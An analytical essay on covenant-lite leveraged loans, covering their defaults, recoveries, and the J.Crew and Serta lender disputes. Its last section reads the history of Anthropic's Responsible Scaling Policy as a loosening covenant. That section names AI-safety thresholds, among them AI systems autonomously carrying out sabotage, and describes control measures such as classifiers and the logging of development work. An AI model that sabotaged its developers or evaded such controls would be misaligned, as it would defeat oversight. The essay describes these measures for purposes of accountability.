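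Prilmeier and Stulz also find that being easy to sell lowers the interest margin on a covenant-lite loan, especially if the borrower is a private company. This could partly explain why the premium in Becker and Ivashina's data almost disappeared. Investors should want more interest for losing the early warning but accept less for a loan they can sell quickly, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

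Covenant-lite loans trade much like bonds, which have never had maintenance covenants. *Securities Laws, Bank Monitoring, and the Choice Between Cov-lite Loans and Bonds* reports that they change hands more often than other leveraged loans, have a smaller gap between buying and selling prices, and are more likely to be used to refinance bonds. Unlike a bond, a covenant-lite loan doesn't have to be registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so a company could get something close to a bond without a bond's legal obligations.

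If this account is right, regulators encouraged something they had warned against. Their joint guidance of March 2013 listed the lack of "meaningful maintenance covenants" among its concerns. Abuzov, Herpfer and Steri (2023), in *Do Banks Compete on Non-Price Terms?*, studied what happened when regulation limited banks' ability to offer covenant-lite loans. Some borrowers stayed with the banks, accepting more covenants in return for lower interest. Financially weaker borrowers either left the leveraged loan market or moved to nonbank lenders, which charged more and asked for fewer covenants. These findings may be compatible with Prilmeier and Stulz, despite the apparent contradiction, because banks faced both a rule against weak terms and a rule against holding risky loans, which can affect a bank's lending in different ways.

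Neither kind of rule can explain the first surge, in 2006 and 2007, because it came before the crisis. Regulation more likely sped up a change that was already under way. Two federal agencies rescinded the 2013 guidance in December 2025, according to PitchBook's *US Private Credit & Middle Market Quarterly Wrap* (2025).

### The test in the bank credit line

Berlin and colleagues say that the tests mostly remained, although all of these explanations assume they disappeared. They read the contracts for 946 leveraged loan deals from 2005 to 2014 and found that 95% of borrowers with a term loan also had a bank credit line, which nearly always kept a maintenance covenant.

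In April 2014, for example, the magazine publisher Time Inc. arranged a $500 million credit line and a $700 million term loan under a single contract as part of its separation from Time Warner. The contract capped its secured debt, after subtracting cash, at 2.75 times earnings. But the cap was for the benefit of the credit line's lenders only, and they could waive or change it without anyone else's consent. CLOs owned more than $260 million of the term loan by the end of 2015 and had no vote on the cap.

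Berlin and colleagues call this arrangement split control rights. It accounted for 1% of deals in 2005, 12% in 2007, none in 2008 and 2009, and more than a third in 2014. Becker and Ivashina had noticed loans in which different lenders had different protections, but thought them too rare to treat separately. According to Berlin and colleagues' evidence, most people used "covenant-lite" to mean these loans.

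The tests in these deals were meaningful. Within about two years, 6.1% of the companies with split control rights reported a violation, compared with 7.8% of the whole sample. The difference disappeared once Berlin and colleagues controlled for the borrower's industry, credit rating and financial results. The limits were somewhat looser than in other leveraged loans but about as strict as in corporate lending generally. The lead bank kept more than a quarter of the credit line on average, over $40 million, so it had good reason to monitor the borrower.

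A borrower might still escape testing if its covenant was springing, meaning that it applied only once the borrower had drawn a certain share of its credit line. Of the split deals, 45% had a springing covenant. In half of those, the bank also limited borrowing to a percentage of the company's inventory and unpaid customer bills, which it checked as often as weekly. In the other half, the median trigger was 17.5% of the credit line and none was above 30%, while 40% of the contracts applied the test as soon as the company drew anything. Almost two-thirds of the borrowers were using their credit lines after two years, and these had drawn over 70% on average. Companies also draw more as they get into trouble, so the test tends to apply when it is most needed.

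Berlin and colleagues agree with Becker and Ivashina that large groups of lenders were hard to bargain with. Between 2006 and 2010, a company that broke a covenant paid more than three times as much to amend its loan if it had borrowed from institutional investors. Becker and Ivashina argue that covenant-lite loans addressed this problem by making renegotiation rarer, while Berlin and colleagues argue that renegotiation remained about as common but was left to a few banks. In their account, the other lenders benefited from the banks' monitoring without having to take part.

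This is a strong objection to treating a 70% or 90% covenant-lite share as the share of borrowers that nobody tests, but it has two limits. First, the 946 deals were drawn from about 8,700 and cover only companies that filed public accounts. Nearly 90% of the excluded deals had borrowers that were probably private, a group that includes many buyouts, where Ivashina and Vallee found the weakest terms. Second, the contracts Berlin and colleagues read run only to 2014. They used a commercial database to show that most institutional loans had split control rights by mid-2018, but that evidence doesn't cover how strict the tests were by then.

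### Looser tests and higher earnings

Moody's has since reviewed more than a hundred leveraged loans from 2024 and 2025 and found that the credit-line tests are becoming permissive. Bloomberg Law's *Dealmaking Competition Erodes Junk Loans’ Last Line of Defense* (2026) reports that Moody's blames competition among lenders for deals. Among loans with a maintenance covenant on the credit line, nearly half allowed debt of more than 8 times EBITDA, 26% allowed more than 9 times and 11% allowed 10 times or more, according to Wallstreetcn's *Moodys Warns* (2026). The limits in a sample from 2019 and 2020 were generally between 4 and 7.35 times. The usual 40% trigger for a springing covenant is also higher than any trigger that Berlin and colleagues found in the split deals without a borrowing limit tied to collateral.

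The company that owes $500 million would breach its limit of 6.5 times EBITDA if its earnings fell below $76.9 million. With a limit of 8, its earnings could fall to $62.5 million, and with a limit of 10, to $50 million. The loosest covenant Moody's saw, in private credit, had a limit of 15. The company would pass that test until its earnings fell to $33.3 million, which is too little to pay its $40 million of interest.

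Some of the increase may reflect borrowers that start with more debt. A company that begins with debt of 7 times its earnings and has a limit of 10 times has headroom of 30%, which is normal in private credit. But that should not reassure its lenders much, because a company that owes 10 times its earnings is in serious trouble regardless of how much debt it started with. Moody's found the double-digit limits mainly in buyouts and in loans that companies took out to pay dividends to their owners.

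The test also depends on the earnings figure, which borrowers can raise with add-backs, such as the savings they expect from a reorganisation. Once the company's EBITDA has fallen to $75 million, $5 million of add-backs is enough to bring its ratio below the 6.5 limit, and many contracts allow far more. If add-backs are capped at 25% of EBITDA, the company can claim $18.75 million, which lowers its ratio from 6.7 to 5.3 before it has made any of the expected savings.

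A looser limit and generous add-backs reinforce each other. These are the levels to which the company's actual earnings could fall before it failed the test:

| Limit (debt divided by EBITDA) | Without add-backs | With add-backs of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | $76.9 million | $61.5 million |
| 8 | $62.5 million | $50 million |
| 10 | $50 million | $40 million |
| 15 | $33.3 million | $26.7 million |

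With a limit of 10 and add-backs of 25%, the company would fail its test at about the time it ran out of money for interest, so the test would give lenders no more warning than a covenant-lite loan would.

The cap is typically 25%, and *Loan Covenant Trends April 2026* (Miller, 2026) puts the average between 25% and 28% for new loans that have one. In the first quarter of 2026, 32% of loans had no cap, and 18% let the company count savings from steps it planned to take up to three years later. Over the previous year, 62% of loans to companies owned by the largest private equity firms had no cap. Incurrence covenants usually use the same adjusted figure, so a company can also borrow more or pay a dividend after its actual earnings have dropped.

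The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has raised the same concern about private credit. Private credit borrowers report debt of 5 to 6 times EBITDA, but the true figure may be closer to 7 without the adjustments to EBITDA, according to Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous*.

Investors win back some terms when money is scarce. The 32% share of loans without a cap was the lowest in three and a half years, down from 45% a quarter earlier, and it came as worries about software companies and oil prices pushed loan prices down. In March 2026, borrowers had to tighten at least one term to sell each of the eight loans that Miller's firm scored. Arclin, a chemicals company raising $1.4 billion, accepted a 25% cap on its adjustments and added protections against several kinds of liability management exercise.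 The changes that Miller lists don't include a maintenance covenant. *Loan Market Covenant Trends* (2026), from the LSTA, the loan market's trade association, found that contracts improved slightly again in the second quarter, but broad adjustments to EBITDA were still standard.

### Why smaller loans kept their tests

Nearly 98% of loans to companies with EBITDA below $50 million still have at least one maintenance covenant, according to ABF Journal. The figure comes from PennantPark, which lends to midsize companies and has an interest in advertising its caution, but other evidence also suggests that smaller deals have more covenants. Nearly half of midsize deals through the third quarter of 2025 had two or more financial covenants, compared with 10% of larger deals.

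Few lenders have the staff and local knowledge to assess such a company, so it can't easily make them compete for its business. Its existing lender often knows the managers personally, while a new one would have to get to know the company from scratch. Ivashina and Vallee add that this dependence makes a long contract less necessary. They found a 53-page loan agreement for a company with EBITDA of about $2.2 million that never defined EBITDA. The 2017 agreement for Outback Steakhouse, whose EBITDA was about $450 million, ran to 170 pages and defined the term in 1,733 words.

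Regular tests are also useful for small companies because their earnings are more likely to fall sharply after a loan closes. Noto reports in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (December 2026) that 18% of private credit borrowers with EBITDA of $10 million to $20 million have lost more than a quarter of their earnings since their loans closed, more than double the rate among somewhat larger companies. When a borrower fails a test, one lender or a handful can settle the matter in a few calls. Sidley describes private credit covenants more as a way to start that conversation while the problem can still be fixed than as a weapon.

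Maintenance covenants are now giving early warnings in private credit. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey, which counts a broken covenant as a default, found that the default rate in private credit rose from 0.8% of the amount owed in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.5% in the third. Covenant breaches accounted for about 98% of the increase, mostly at smaller companies. Chris Cessna, a managing director at the bank, told Noto that a breach is an early warning that often ends in a waiver or an amendment rather than a loss.

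Larger private credit deals suggest that the difficulty of getting many lenders to agree does not fully explain why covenants weakened. These deals also have only one lender or a small group, yet their tests are looser than those for small companies. Moody's found the limit of 15 times EBITDA in these larger deals, along with springing covenants that apply only after the borrower has drawn half of its credit line. Big private funds compete hard with each other and with banks for a limited number of buyouts, and ABF Journal reports that borrowers and their owners have used that competition to negotiate the removal of protections.

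## Defaults, recoveries and disputes among lenders after the tests were gone

Lenders who give up maintenance covenants can lose money if more borrowers default or if they recover less from each default. There is little evidence that covenant-lite loans default more often. Recoveries on them have usually been lower, but much of the gap comes from other features of the loans. Some lenders have also lost money to other lenders in the same loan, through contract terms that have little to do with the quarterly test.

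### Expected loss

The average yearly loss on a group of loans depends on both figures:

expected loss = default rate × (1 − recovery rate)

Suppose 4% of loans default each year and lenders recover 70% of what they are owed, the top of the 65–70% range that *Loan investors brace for lower recoveries* gives as the American historical average. The expected loss is 4% × 30%, or 1.2% of the amount lent. If recovery falls to 60%, the loss rises to 4% × 40%, or 1.6%. On $500 million of loans, that is $8 million a year instead of $6 million, even though no more companies have defaulted. The default rate would have to fall to 3% to bring the loss back to 1.2%.

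The extra 0.4% is 40 basis points, far more than the 9 basis points of extra interest that covenant-lite loans paid by 2014 in Becker and Ivashina's data. *Contracting Costs, Covenant-Lite Lending, and Reputational Capital* (Badoer, Emin and James, 2023) found that, among loans that financed acquisitions by private equity firms between 2005 and 2018, covenant-lite loans had interest margins 43 to 65 basis points lower than loans with tests made to borrowers with the same credit rating.

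Either investors mispriced the risk or covenant-lite borrowers were safer than their ratings implied. Badoer and colleagues favour the second explanation. Private equity firms borrow often, so they have reason to treat lenders well, and lenders may trust the best of them without a test. When more of a firm's funds fell into the bottom quarter for performance, its next deal was about 5.6 percentage points less likely to be covenant-lite. If lenders choose their covenant-lite borrowers this way, a simple comparison of losses will understate the harm from dropping the test.

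### Why a missing test can delay a default

Suppose a buyer would pay six times EBITDA for the company that owes $500 million. If the loan limits debt to 6.5 times EBITDA, the lenders can step in when earnings drop to $75 million and the business is worth $450 million, or 90% of the debt. Without that test, they may have to wait until earnings drop to $40 million and the company can't pay its interest. The business is then worth $240 million, so they can recover at most 48%. The company gets into trouble once in either case, but the delay costs the lenders up to $210 million.

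Removing the tests could raise or lower the number of defaults. Lenders who intervene early may save a company that would otherwise have collapsed, or they may push a viable one into bankruptcy. Some companies that would have failed a test improve before they run out of cash. If these effects roughly cancel out, the default rate stays the same while lenders recover less from the companies that default.

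Losing the tests doesn't have to reduce recoveries. In *Covenant-Lite Loans*, the fund manager Loomis Sayles criticises rating agencies for assuming that a troubled company can only lose value over time. Prices were low during the 2008 crisis and higher two years later. If buyers in a crisis would pay only four times EBITDA, the company with earnings of $75 million would fetch $300 million, or 60% of its debt. Waiting until buyers would pay six times again would raise that to 90%, provided earnings held steady. Some owners also used the time to persuade bondholders to accept less than they were owed, which reduced the company's debt without touching the loans. The argument is sound for a company caught in a temporary recession but much weaker for one that is losing its customers permanently.

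Default rates also depend on what counts as a default. The S&P index that Badoer and colleagues use counts bankruptcies, missed interest payments and downgrades to the lowest rating, but not covenant breaches. Houlihan Lokey's figures for private credit include breaches. A market with regular tests can therefore show more defaults just because its lenders find trouble sooner. Similarly, an AI developer that tests its models thoroughly may report dangerous capabilities more often than one that does little testing.

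### The financial crisis, 2008 to 2010

Covenant-lite loans came through the financial crisis well. The default rate that Fitch, a rating agency, calculates for institutional loans climbed to 10%, according to the LSTA (2022). ABL Advisor's *Expectations for Recovery on Covenant-Lite Loans in the Middle Market* (2019) reports that 5.19% of covenant-lite loans defaulted in 2009, compared with 10.81% of loans with maintenance covenants. Both figures come from an investment blog, but the S&P index also shows lower default rates for covenant-lite loans. Recoveries in that downturn did not suggest any extra risk either, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Leveraged Finance* (2018).

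None of these comparisons adjusts for borrower quality. S&P called the recovery data inconclusive because there were few cases and because the companies that got covenant-lite loans before the crisis were generally thought to be stronger. Many of the loans were also only two or three years old. A company that had borrowed in 2007 had no test to fail and years to go before repayment, so it could hardly default in 2009 except by missing an interest payment.

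How loans without covenants performed also depended on when they were made. The BIS's *Have lenders become complacent in the market for syndicated loans?* (2011) tracked changes in borrowers' credit ratings after they signed. Borrowers that got loans without covenants at the height of the crisis did better than those whose loans had them, whereas between 2000 and the crisis they had done worse. The BIS, which serves central banks, concludes that when money was scarce, lenders waived covenants mainly for safer companies. Its sample covers the whole world and includes borrowers with little debt, so it is only rough evidence about leveraged loans. Still, it suggests that the good record from the crisis reflects whom lenders trusted more than whether tests are useful.

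As covenant-lite loans became normal, the companies borrowing through them became more typical. By 2017 these companies were defaulting at the same rate as other American companies with low credit ratings, and recoveries on their defaulted loans were gradually worsening, according to Moody's *Weak structures of cov-lite loans* (2017).

### Comparing similar loans

Two academic studies have tried to isolate the effect of the missing test on recoveries. Davydenko and colleagues compared 119 defaulted covenant-lite loans and credit lines with 1,776 that had maintenance covenants. Lenders recovered an average of 56.7% on the covenant-lite debt and 76% on the rest.

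Most of that gap came from the loans' place in the queue for repayment. A first-lien loan has the first claim on the collateral, and a second-lien loan is paid from what remains. Of the debt with maintenance covenants, 85.5% was first-lien, compared with 48.7% of the covenant-lite debt. The covenant-lite group also contained fewer bank credit lines, which tend to recover more than term loans. Davydenko and colleagues adjusted for these differences in turn:

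| Adjustment | Recovery gap |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 points |
| Term loan or credit line | 14.1 points |
| Term loan or credit line, and rank of the collateral | Under 5 points, not statistically significant |
| The same, and how Moody's valued the recovery | Close to zero |

They also found that covenant-lite loans were 0.59 percentage points more likely to default, but half of that difference disappeared once they allowed for how much debt the company had, and the rest was not statistically significant. Badoer and colleagues reached a similar result with 216 term loans from 119 bankruptcies between 2005 and 2018. Recovery averaged 55.9% for covenant-lite loans and 67.6% for the others, but did not differ significantly between loans of equal priority.

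This is the best evidence that the missing test did little harm, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Badoer and colleagues had only 60 covenant-lite loans, too few to detect a small difference reliably. At a 4% annual default rate, a 5-point gap in recoveries would still cost lenders 0.2% of their money each year. And the adjustments that Davydenko and colleagues describe account for the loan and how Moody's valued it, but not for the state of the economy when the company defaulted.

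Results from small samples can also reverse depending on the date of measurement. The LSTA (2018) reports Fitch's findings on loans that defaulted in 2016. Thirty days after default, covenant-lite loans traded at 64% of face value and loans with full covenants at 83%. By the time the companies emerged from bankruptcy, the covenant-lite loans were worth 82% and the others 63%. Many of the borrowers were energy companies and retailers, whose prices had swung sharply.

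The LSTA suggests that the structure of a company's debt matters more for recovery than its covenants. When a company fails, the debt that ranks below a loan takes losses first. Loans with 75% of the company's debt below them recovered an average of 93%, while those with 25% or less recovered 69%. In large buyouts, the share of debt below the first-lien loan shrank from 35% in 2007 to 22% in 2017. That year Moody's forecast recoveries of just over 60% on recent first-lien loans, compared with a long-term average of 85%. It expected the drop whether or not a loan had tests. Much of the later fall in recoveries would therefore probably have happened even if lenders had kept every maintenance covenant.

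### The pandemic in 2020

Fitch's default rate peaked at only 4.5% in the pandemic and then fell to 0.6%, according to the LSTA, which partly credits government relief. Holders of bonds and loans recovered an average of 45 cents on the dollar, down from 59 cents in the financial crisis of 2008–09, according to ABI's *Lenders Struggle to Recoup Losses after U.S. Corporate Debt Defaults*. The article links the poor recoveries to loose lending standards and changes in how companies structured their debt. Neither the default rate nor the recovery figures separate covenant-lite loans from others, so they don't isolate the effect of losing the tests.

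The pandemic also provided the strongest practical argument for lending without tests. GlobalCapital's *Cov-lite has gone pretty well so far* argues that maintenance covenants would have put many companies into technical default at once, on their June test date. Restructuring lawyers were already overworked, and a few hedge funds could have held out for large fees and pushed healthy companies into bankruptcy. This is plausible for a brief shock that hit nearly everyone. But government support rescued many borrowers before their lenders had to decide anything, so the episode is a poor guide to an ordinary downturn.

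Davydenko and colleagues found that from January 2000 to July 2020, the returns on leveraged loans relative to investment-grade bonds were unrelated to the share of loans that were covenant-lite. Their data end a few months into the pandemic, before lenders knew how much they would recover from companies that failed because of it.

### Higher interest rates, 2022 to 2026

Between 2023 and mid-2025, lenders recovered an average of 57% on first-lien covenant-lite loans and 66% on first-lien loans with maintenance covenants, according to Moody's figures in InvestmentNews. The averages since the 2008 crisis were higher, at 64% and 75% respectively. At a 4% default rate, the recent nine-point gap would cost covenant-lite lenders an extra 0.36% a year.

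Because both groups are first-lien, this comparison avoids the biggest problem in the earlier data. But the published figures aren't adjusted for borrower quality or for how much debt ranked below the loans, and only seven loans in Moody's sample of 31 bankruptcies and 48 distressed exchanges had strong covenants. (In a distressed exchange, lenders accept new debt or other terms worth less than they were promised.) Moody's also counts a loan as covenant-lite if its only test applies when the company draws heavily on its credit line. Moody's explanation is that weak borrowers put off bankruptcy, then restructure after losing much of their value. The figures fit that explanation, but seven loans with strong covenants are too few to establish it.

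Lenders without a test may also bear the cost. *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency* studies the spread of springing covenants and finds that senior creditors recovered about as much as before, while junior and unsecured creditors recovered significantly less. An average for senior loans alone would not show that loss.

Many borrowers now restructure without going bankrupt. Fitch's default rate for American leveraged loans was 4.9% in the year to March 2026, with liability management exercises accounting for 3.3 points and all other defaults for 1.6, according to Miller's *Q1 LMT Covenant, Spread Changes Pre- and Post-Transaction, By the Numbers* (2026). EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027* (2026) gives a rate of 1.96% for October 2026. The lower figure shows a fall in defaults only if both rates treat liability management exercises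 in the same way.

Distressed exchanges often postpone a failure rather than prevent it. Moody's Analytics studied about 1,200 borrowers and found that roughly a quarter of those that went through a distressed exchange later went bankrupt or missed a payment, as Bloomberg's *Distressed-Debt Deals Often End in ‘Hard Default,’ Moody’s Warns* (2026) reports. The share was more than a third when it included those that restructured again. Over 70% of the later bankruptcies and missed payments came within two years, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Rise in distressed restructurings may have ‘deferred’ private credit stress* (2026), and flexible covenants were one reason so many of the deals had held up until then. The companies that restructured in 2023 and 2024 were entering their riskiest period in May 2026, so the full losses on loans made when credit was easy are not yet known.

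J.P. Morgan Asset Management forecasts a default rate of 4.5% for 2027 and cites recoveries of about 36 cents on the dollar, according to EconoTimes. At those rates, lenders would lose 2.9% in a year. If they recovered 70 cents on the dollar, the same default rate would cost them 1.35%.

The record by covenant type is thin, and there is no comparable split for 2020:

| Defaults covered | Measure | Covenant-lite | With maintenance covenants | Adjustment | Source |
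|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Default rate | 5.19% | 10.81% | None | ABL Advisor |
| 2005–2018 | Recovery, term loans | 55.9% | 67.6% | Gap not significant at equal priority | Badoer and colleagues |
| 2016 | Value on leaving bankruptcy | 82% | 63% | None | LSTA, from Fitch |
| 2023 to mid-2025 | Recovery, first-lien loans | 57% | 66% | First-lien only | InvestmentNews, from Moody's |

The 2025 collapse of First Brands, an auto-parts maker, doesn't belong in this record. FTI Consulting's *2026 Leveraged Loan Market Survey* (2026) describes it as an alleged mass fraud. It would be wrong to assume its loans lacked a maintenance covenant. A test of debt against EBITDA also gives no warning if the borrower has invented the figures.

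### J.Crew and the trademarks

The clothing retailer J.Crew gave its name to a method of moving collateral out of lenders' reach. The borrower transfers assets to an unrestricted subsidiary, a company that it owns but that the loan contract doesn't bind, so those assets no longer secure the loan.

J.Crew's loan contract limited how much it could transfer to unrestricted subsidiaries, but the company got around the limit by combining two exceptions. The first let it invest up to about $250 million in subsidiaries that were bound by the contract but did not guarantee the loan. The second, which lawyers call the J.Crew trapdoor, let such a subsidiary pass on whatever it had received under the first to an unrestricted subsidiary. In December 2016, J.Crew used the two in turn to move a 72% share of the rights in its American trademarks, which it valued at $250 million.

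In 2017, J.Crew offered holders of its parent company's debt new notes secured by the trademarks. These investors had ranked behind the term loan's lenders but now had first claim on some of the company's most valuable property. Most of the term loan's lenders accepted the arrangement in return for concessions.

Lenders who objected sued in New York (*Eaton Vance Management v. Wilmington Savings Fund Society*). The trial court dismissed most of their claims in 2018 but let part of the case continue, and an appeals court agreed in 2019. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, before any court had decided whether the original transfer was valid. According to ABL Advisor, PetSmart and Neiman Marcus also moved assets away from their lenders.

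### Serta and the lenders left behind

In June 2020, the mattress maker Serta Simmons made a deal with a majority of its lenders at the expense of the others. The majority lent it $200 million of new money and exchanged about $1.2 billion of existing loans for $875 million of new ones. The new money ranked first and the exchanged loans second, so the excluded lenders dropped to third. Some of the excluded lenders had proposed another deal, in which Serta would have moved collateral to a new subsidiary, much as J.Crew had.

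Baird's *Three Faces of Creditor-on-Creditor Aggression* uses an example to show why a majority might agree to such a deal even if it harms the lenders as a group. A company owes $100 million and will be worth either $130 million or $90 million, with equal probability, so its debt is worth 95 cents on the dollar. The company then proposes a riskier plan that would make it worth either $150 million or $50 million, and offers half of its lenders first claim if they approve.

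| Expected value | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured lenders' debt | 95 cents on the dollar | 100 cents |
| Excluded lenders' debt | 95 cents on the dollar | 50 cents |
| Owners' stake | $15 million | $25 million |
| Whole company | $110 million | $100 million |

The favoured lenders and the owners both gain, so the deal goes ahead even though it destroys $10 million of value. Baird thinks deals this wasteful are rare in practice, and that a similar deal can sometimes bring in money that saves a company. He also points out that if lenders are all alike and hold many loans, each will win about as often as it loses. That is less reassuring for a small CLO manager with hundreds of positions, who may seldom be able to organise a majority.

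Loan contracts give each lender some rights, known as sacred rights, that a majority can't take away. Serta's lenders each had a right to a proportional share of repayments. But the contract made an exception for "open market" purchases, and Serta argued that the exchange was one. The contract also allowed a majority to approve new debt that ranked ahead of the existing loans.

Serta filed for bankruptcy in January 2023, and the bankruptcy court in Houston accepted its argument that year. On December 31, 2024, four and a half years after the deal, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision. It held that an open market purchase takes place on the market where investors ordinarily trade such loans, which excludes a private exchange with chosen lenders. On the same day, a New York appeals court upheld a similar deal by the telecoms company Mitel, because Mitel's contract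 allowed it to purchase loans without requiring an open market.

### What a maintenance covenant would have changed

A quarterly test might have helped J.Crew's lenders, because a breach would have let them demand tighter terms, including an end to the trapdoor, in return for a waiver. If the contract had barred such transfers during a default, a breach would also have blocked the transfer. But J.Crew could have moved the trademarks while still passing the test, because the exceptions didn't depend on its financial health.

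A test would have done even less for the lenders whom Serta excluded, because a majority of lenders normally decides whether to waive a breach, and the majority had sided with Serta. The excluded lenders needed an individual right that the others couldn't vote away.

The same loose terms appear in bonds, which never had maintenance covenants. Moody's Ratings (2026) lists asset transfers and Serta-style deals among the risks in bonds issued by companies that private equity firms own. Lenders' losses in a liability management exercise therefore should not all be attributed to covenant-lite lending. Without the test, lenders mainly lose time, and the loose terms determine what the borrower and a group of favoured lenders can do with that time.

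The two kinds of harm are hard to separate in the recovery data. The academic studies adjust for a loan's priority at the time of default, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the test. But if an earlier deal had lowered the loan's priority, the adjustment would hide the resulting loss. This is probably a minor problem for Badoer and colleagues, whose data end in 2018, before Serta's deal. It would matter much more in a study of later years.

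### Blocking clauses, but few new tests

Lenders responded by writing rules against the methods that had hurt them. A J.Crew blocker stops the borrower from moving important assets, usually intellectual property, to an unrestricted subsidiary. A Serta blocker requires each affected lender's consent before its loan can drop in rank, often with an exception if that lender had the chance to take part in the new debt. A Chewy blocker, named after a PetSmart subsidiary, stops a subsidiary's guarantee of the loan from ending merely because the borrower has given up some of the subsidiary's shares.

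All three were close to standard in new American leveraged loans by the first half of 2026, according to 9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026). Borrowers could also add less first-lien debt, 0.28 times EBITDA compared with 0.46 in the previous half-year. But other terms loosened. In 43% of private equity deals, up from 26%, the borrower had an allowance that grew each quarter and could not shrink after a bad one. Only two of these deals had a general clause against liability management exercises, so a borrower may still be able to carry one out by a new method.

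Lenders demand the strongest terms after a company has already run into trouble. Miller compared the original loans of companies that completed liability management exercises in the first quarter of 2026 with the loans that replaced them. On a scale from 1 (most protective) to 5 (least protective), the average score improved from 3.53 to 2.07. All the new loans had J.Crew and Serta blockers, and the average interest margin rose by 237 basis points, the largest increase on record.

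Maintenance covenants have not made a similar return. Most large leveraged loans still lacked them in 2025, and some of the remaining tests were getting looser, as Bloomberg Law reported. Neither 9fin nor Miller lists new maintenance covenants among the improvements in 2026.

Lenders probably restored blockers but not quarterly tests because blockers are less of a burden. A blocker places almost no burden on a healthy borrower, and lenders don't have to negotiate unless someone wants to change it. A quarterly test can produce a false alarm at any company, and dozens of lenders must then agree on what to do. In private credit, one lender typically holds the entire loan and so gets the full benefit of monitoring it. *Private Credit Markets* (2026) gives this as one reason that tests survived there.

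## Anthropic's pause commitment, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy worked much like a maintenance covenant. It set levels of dangerous ability, required regular tests, and committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the right protections were ready. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met one of its most serious thresholds, but by then its policy no longer called for a pause. Later that month the company disclosed that it had voluntarily delayed its next model.

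### Version 1.0: fixed tests and an emergency exception

Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023. It sorted models and their protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) recalls that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because the models that would need them were several generations away. According to Williams and Freund's summary of the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's protections in place before a model reached that level.

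The testing terms were exact, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Anthropic had to test every three months, spend 1% of computing power on drawing out what a model could do, and leave a sixfold buffer between its current models and the dangerous level. The board approved the tests in advance. A model that reached one threshold, the ability to replicate and adapt without human help, would automatically need ASL-3 protections.

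Anthropic did not keep to every term. In the update log on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and left basic prompting techniques out of some of the tests. In one area it relied on rough predictions instead of testing for the sixfold buffer. Lenders usually waive lapses this small. Anthropic excused them itself, saying they posed minimal risk, and then loosened the terms. It doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped both the 1% rule and the fixed buffer. It explained that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to rush. That is plausible, but a borrower would have had to convince its lenders of it before the terms could change.

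Version 1.0 also had a very narrow competitor clause. Williams and Freund quote it as applying only in an "extreme emergency", when Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. Their example is a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent, where AI would help with the defense.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: a wider exception

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic replaced the tests it had specified in advance with a duty to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. This can be stricter than a fixed test, since the company has to show that a model is safe, but it leaves no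 particular test for a model to fail.

Self-replication became a "checkpoint" that triggered more evaluation instead of automatic protections, because Anthropic no longer thought the original level justified ASL-3. The new version also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. In March 2025, version 2.1 split this threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time models reached the level below.

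Version 2.2, of May 2025, reduced the security that ASL-3 required by excusing Anthropic from defending against any sophisticated insider. Earlier versions had made this exception for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger of weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's refusals, so the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. The argument is reasonable for that threat, but Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in the same month, and a lender would look hard at a borrower that asked to narrow a covenant just as it was about to apply.

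The larger change was to the competitor clause. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into urging the US government to regulate. The exception no longer required an emergency or a bad actor. A loan contract with the same term would let a company skip its quarterly test because a competitor had borrowed without one. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude from it that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle.

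### Version 3.0: what Anthropic removed, kept and added

Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, moved the condition from the footnote to the center of the policy. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- helping expert-backed teams to make new ones, with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe
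- automated research, at first defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks every developer should do. The two lists differ most for automated research. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

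Some of them had been Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic now only recommends what the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4, which is security strong enough to stop state-backed groups from stealing a model. It has removed the higher safety levels and the language that implied a pause. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and stopped mentioning cyber operations, which Williams and Freund note it did without explanation.

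Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, including classifiers that screen conversations for weapons content. To let outsiders see what it is doing, it must also now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. In the report, Anthropic must state whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and why the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must also approve it.

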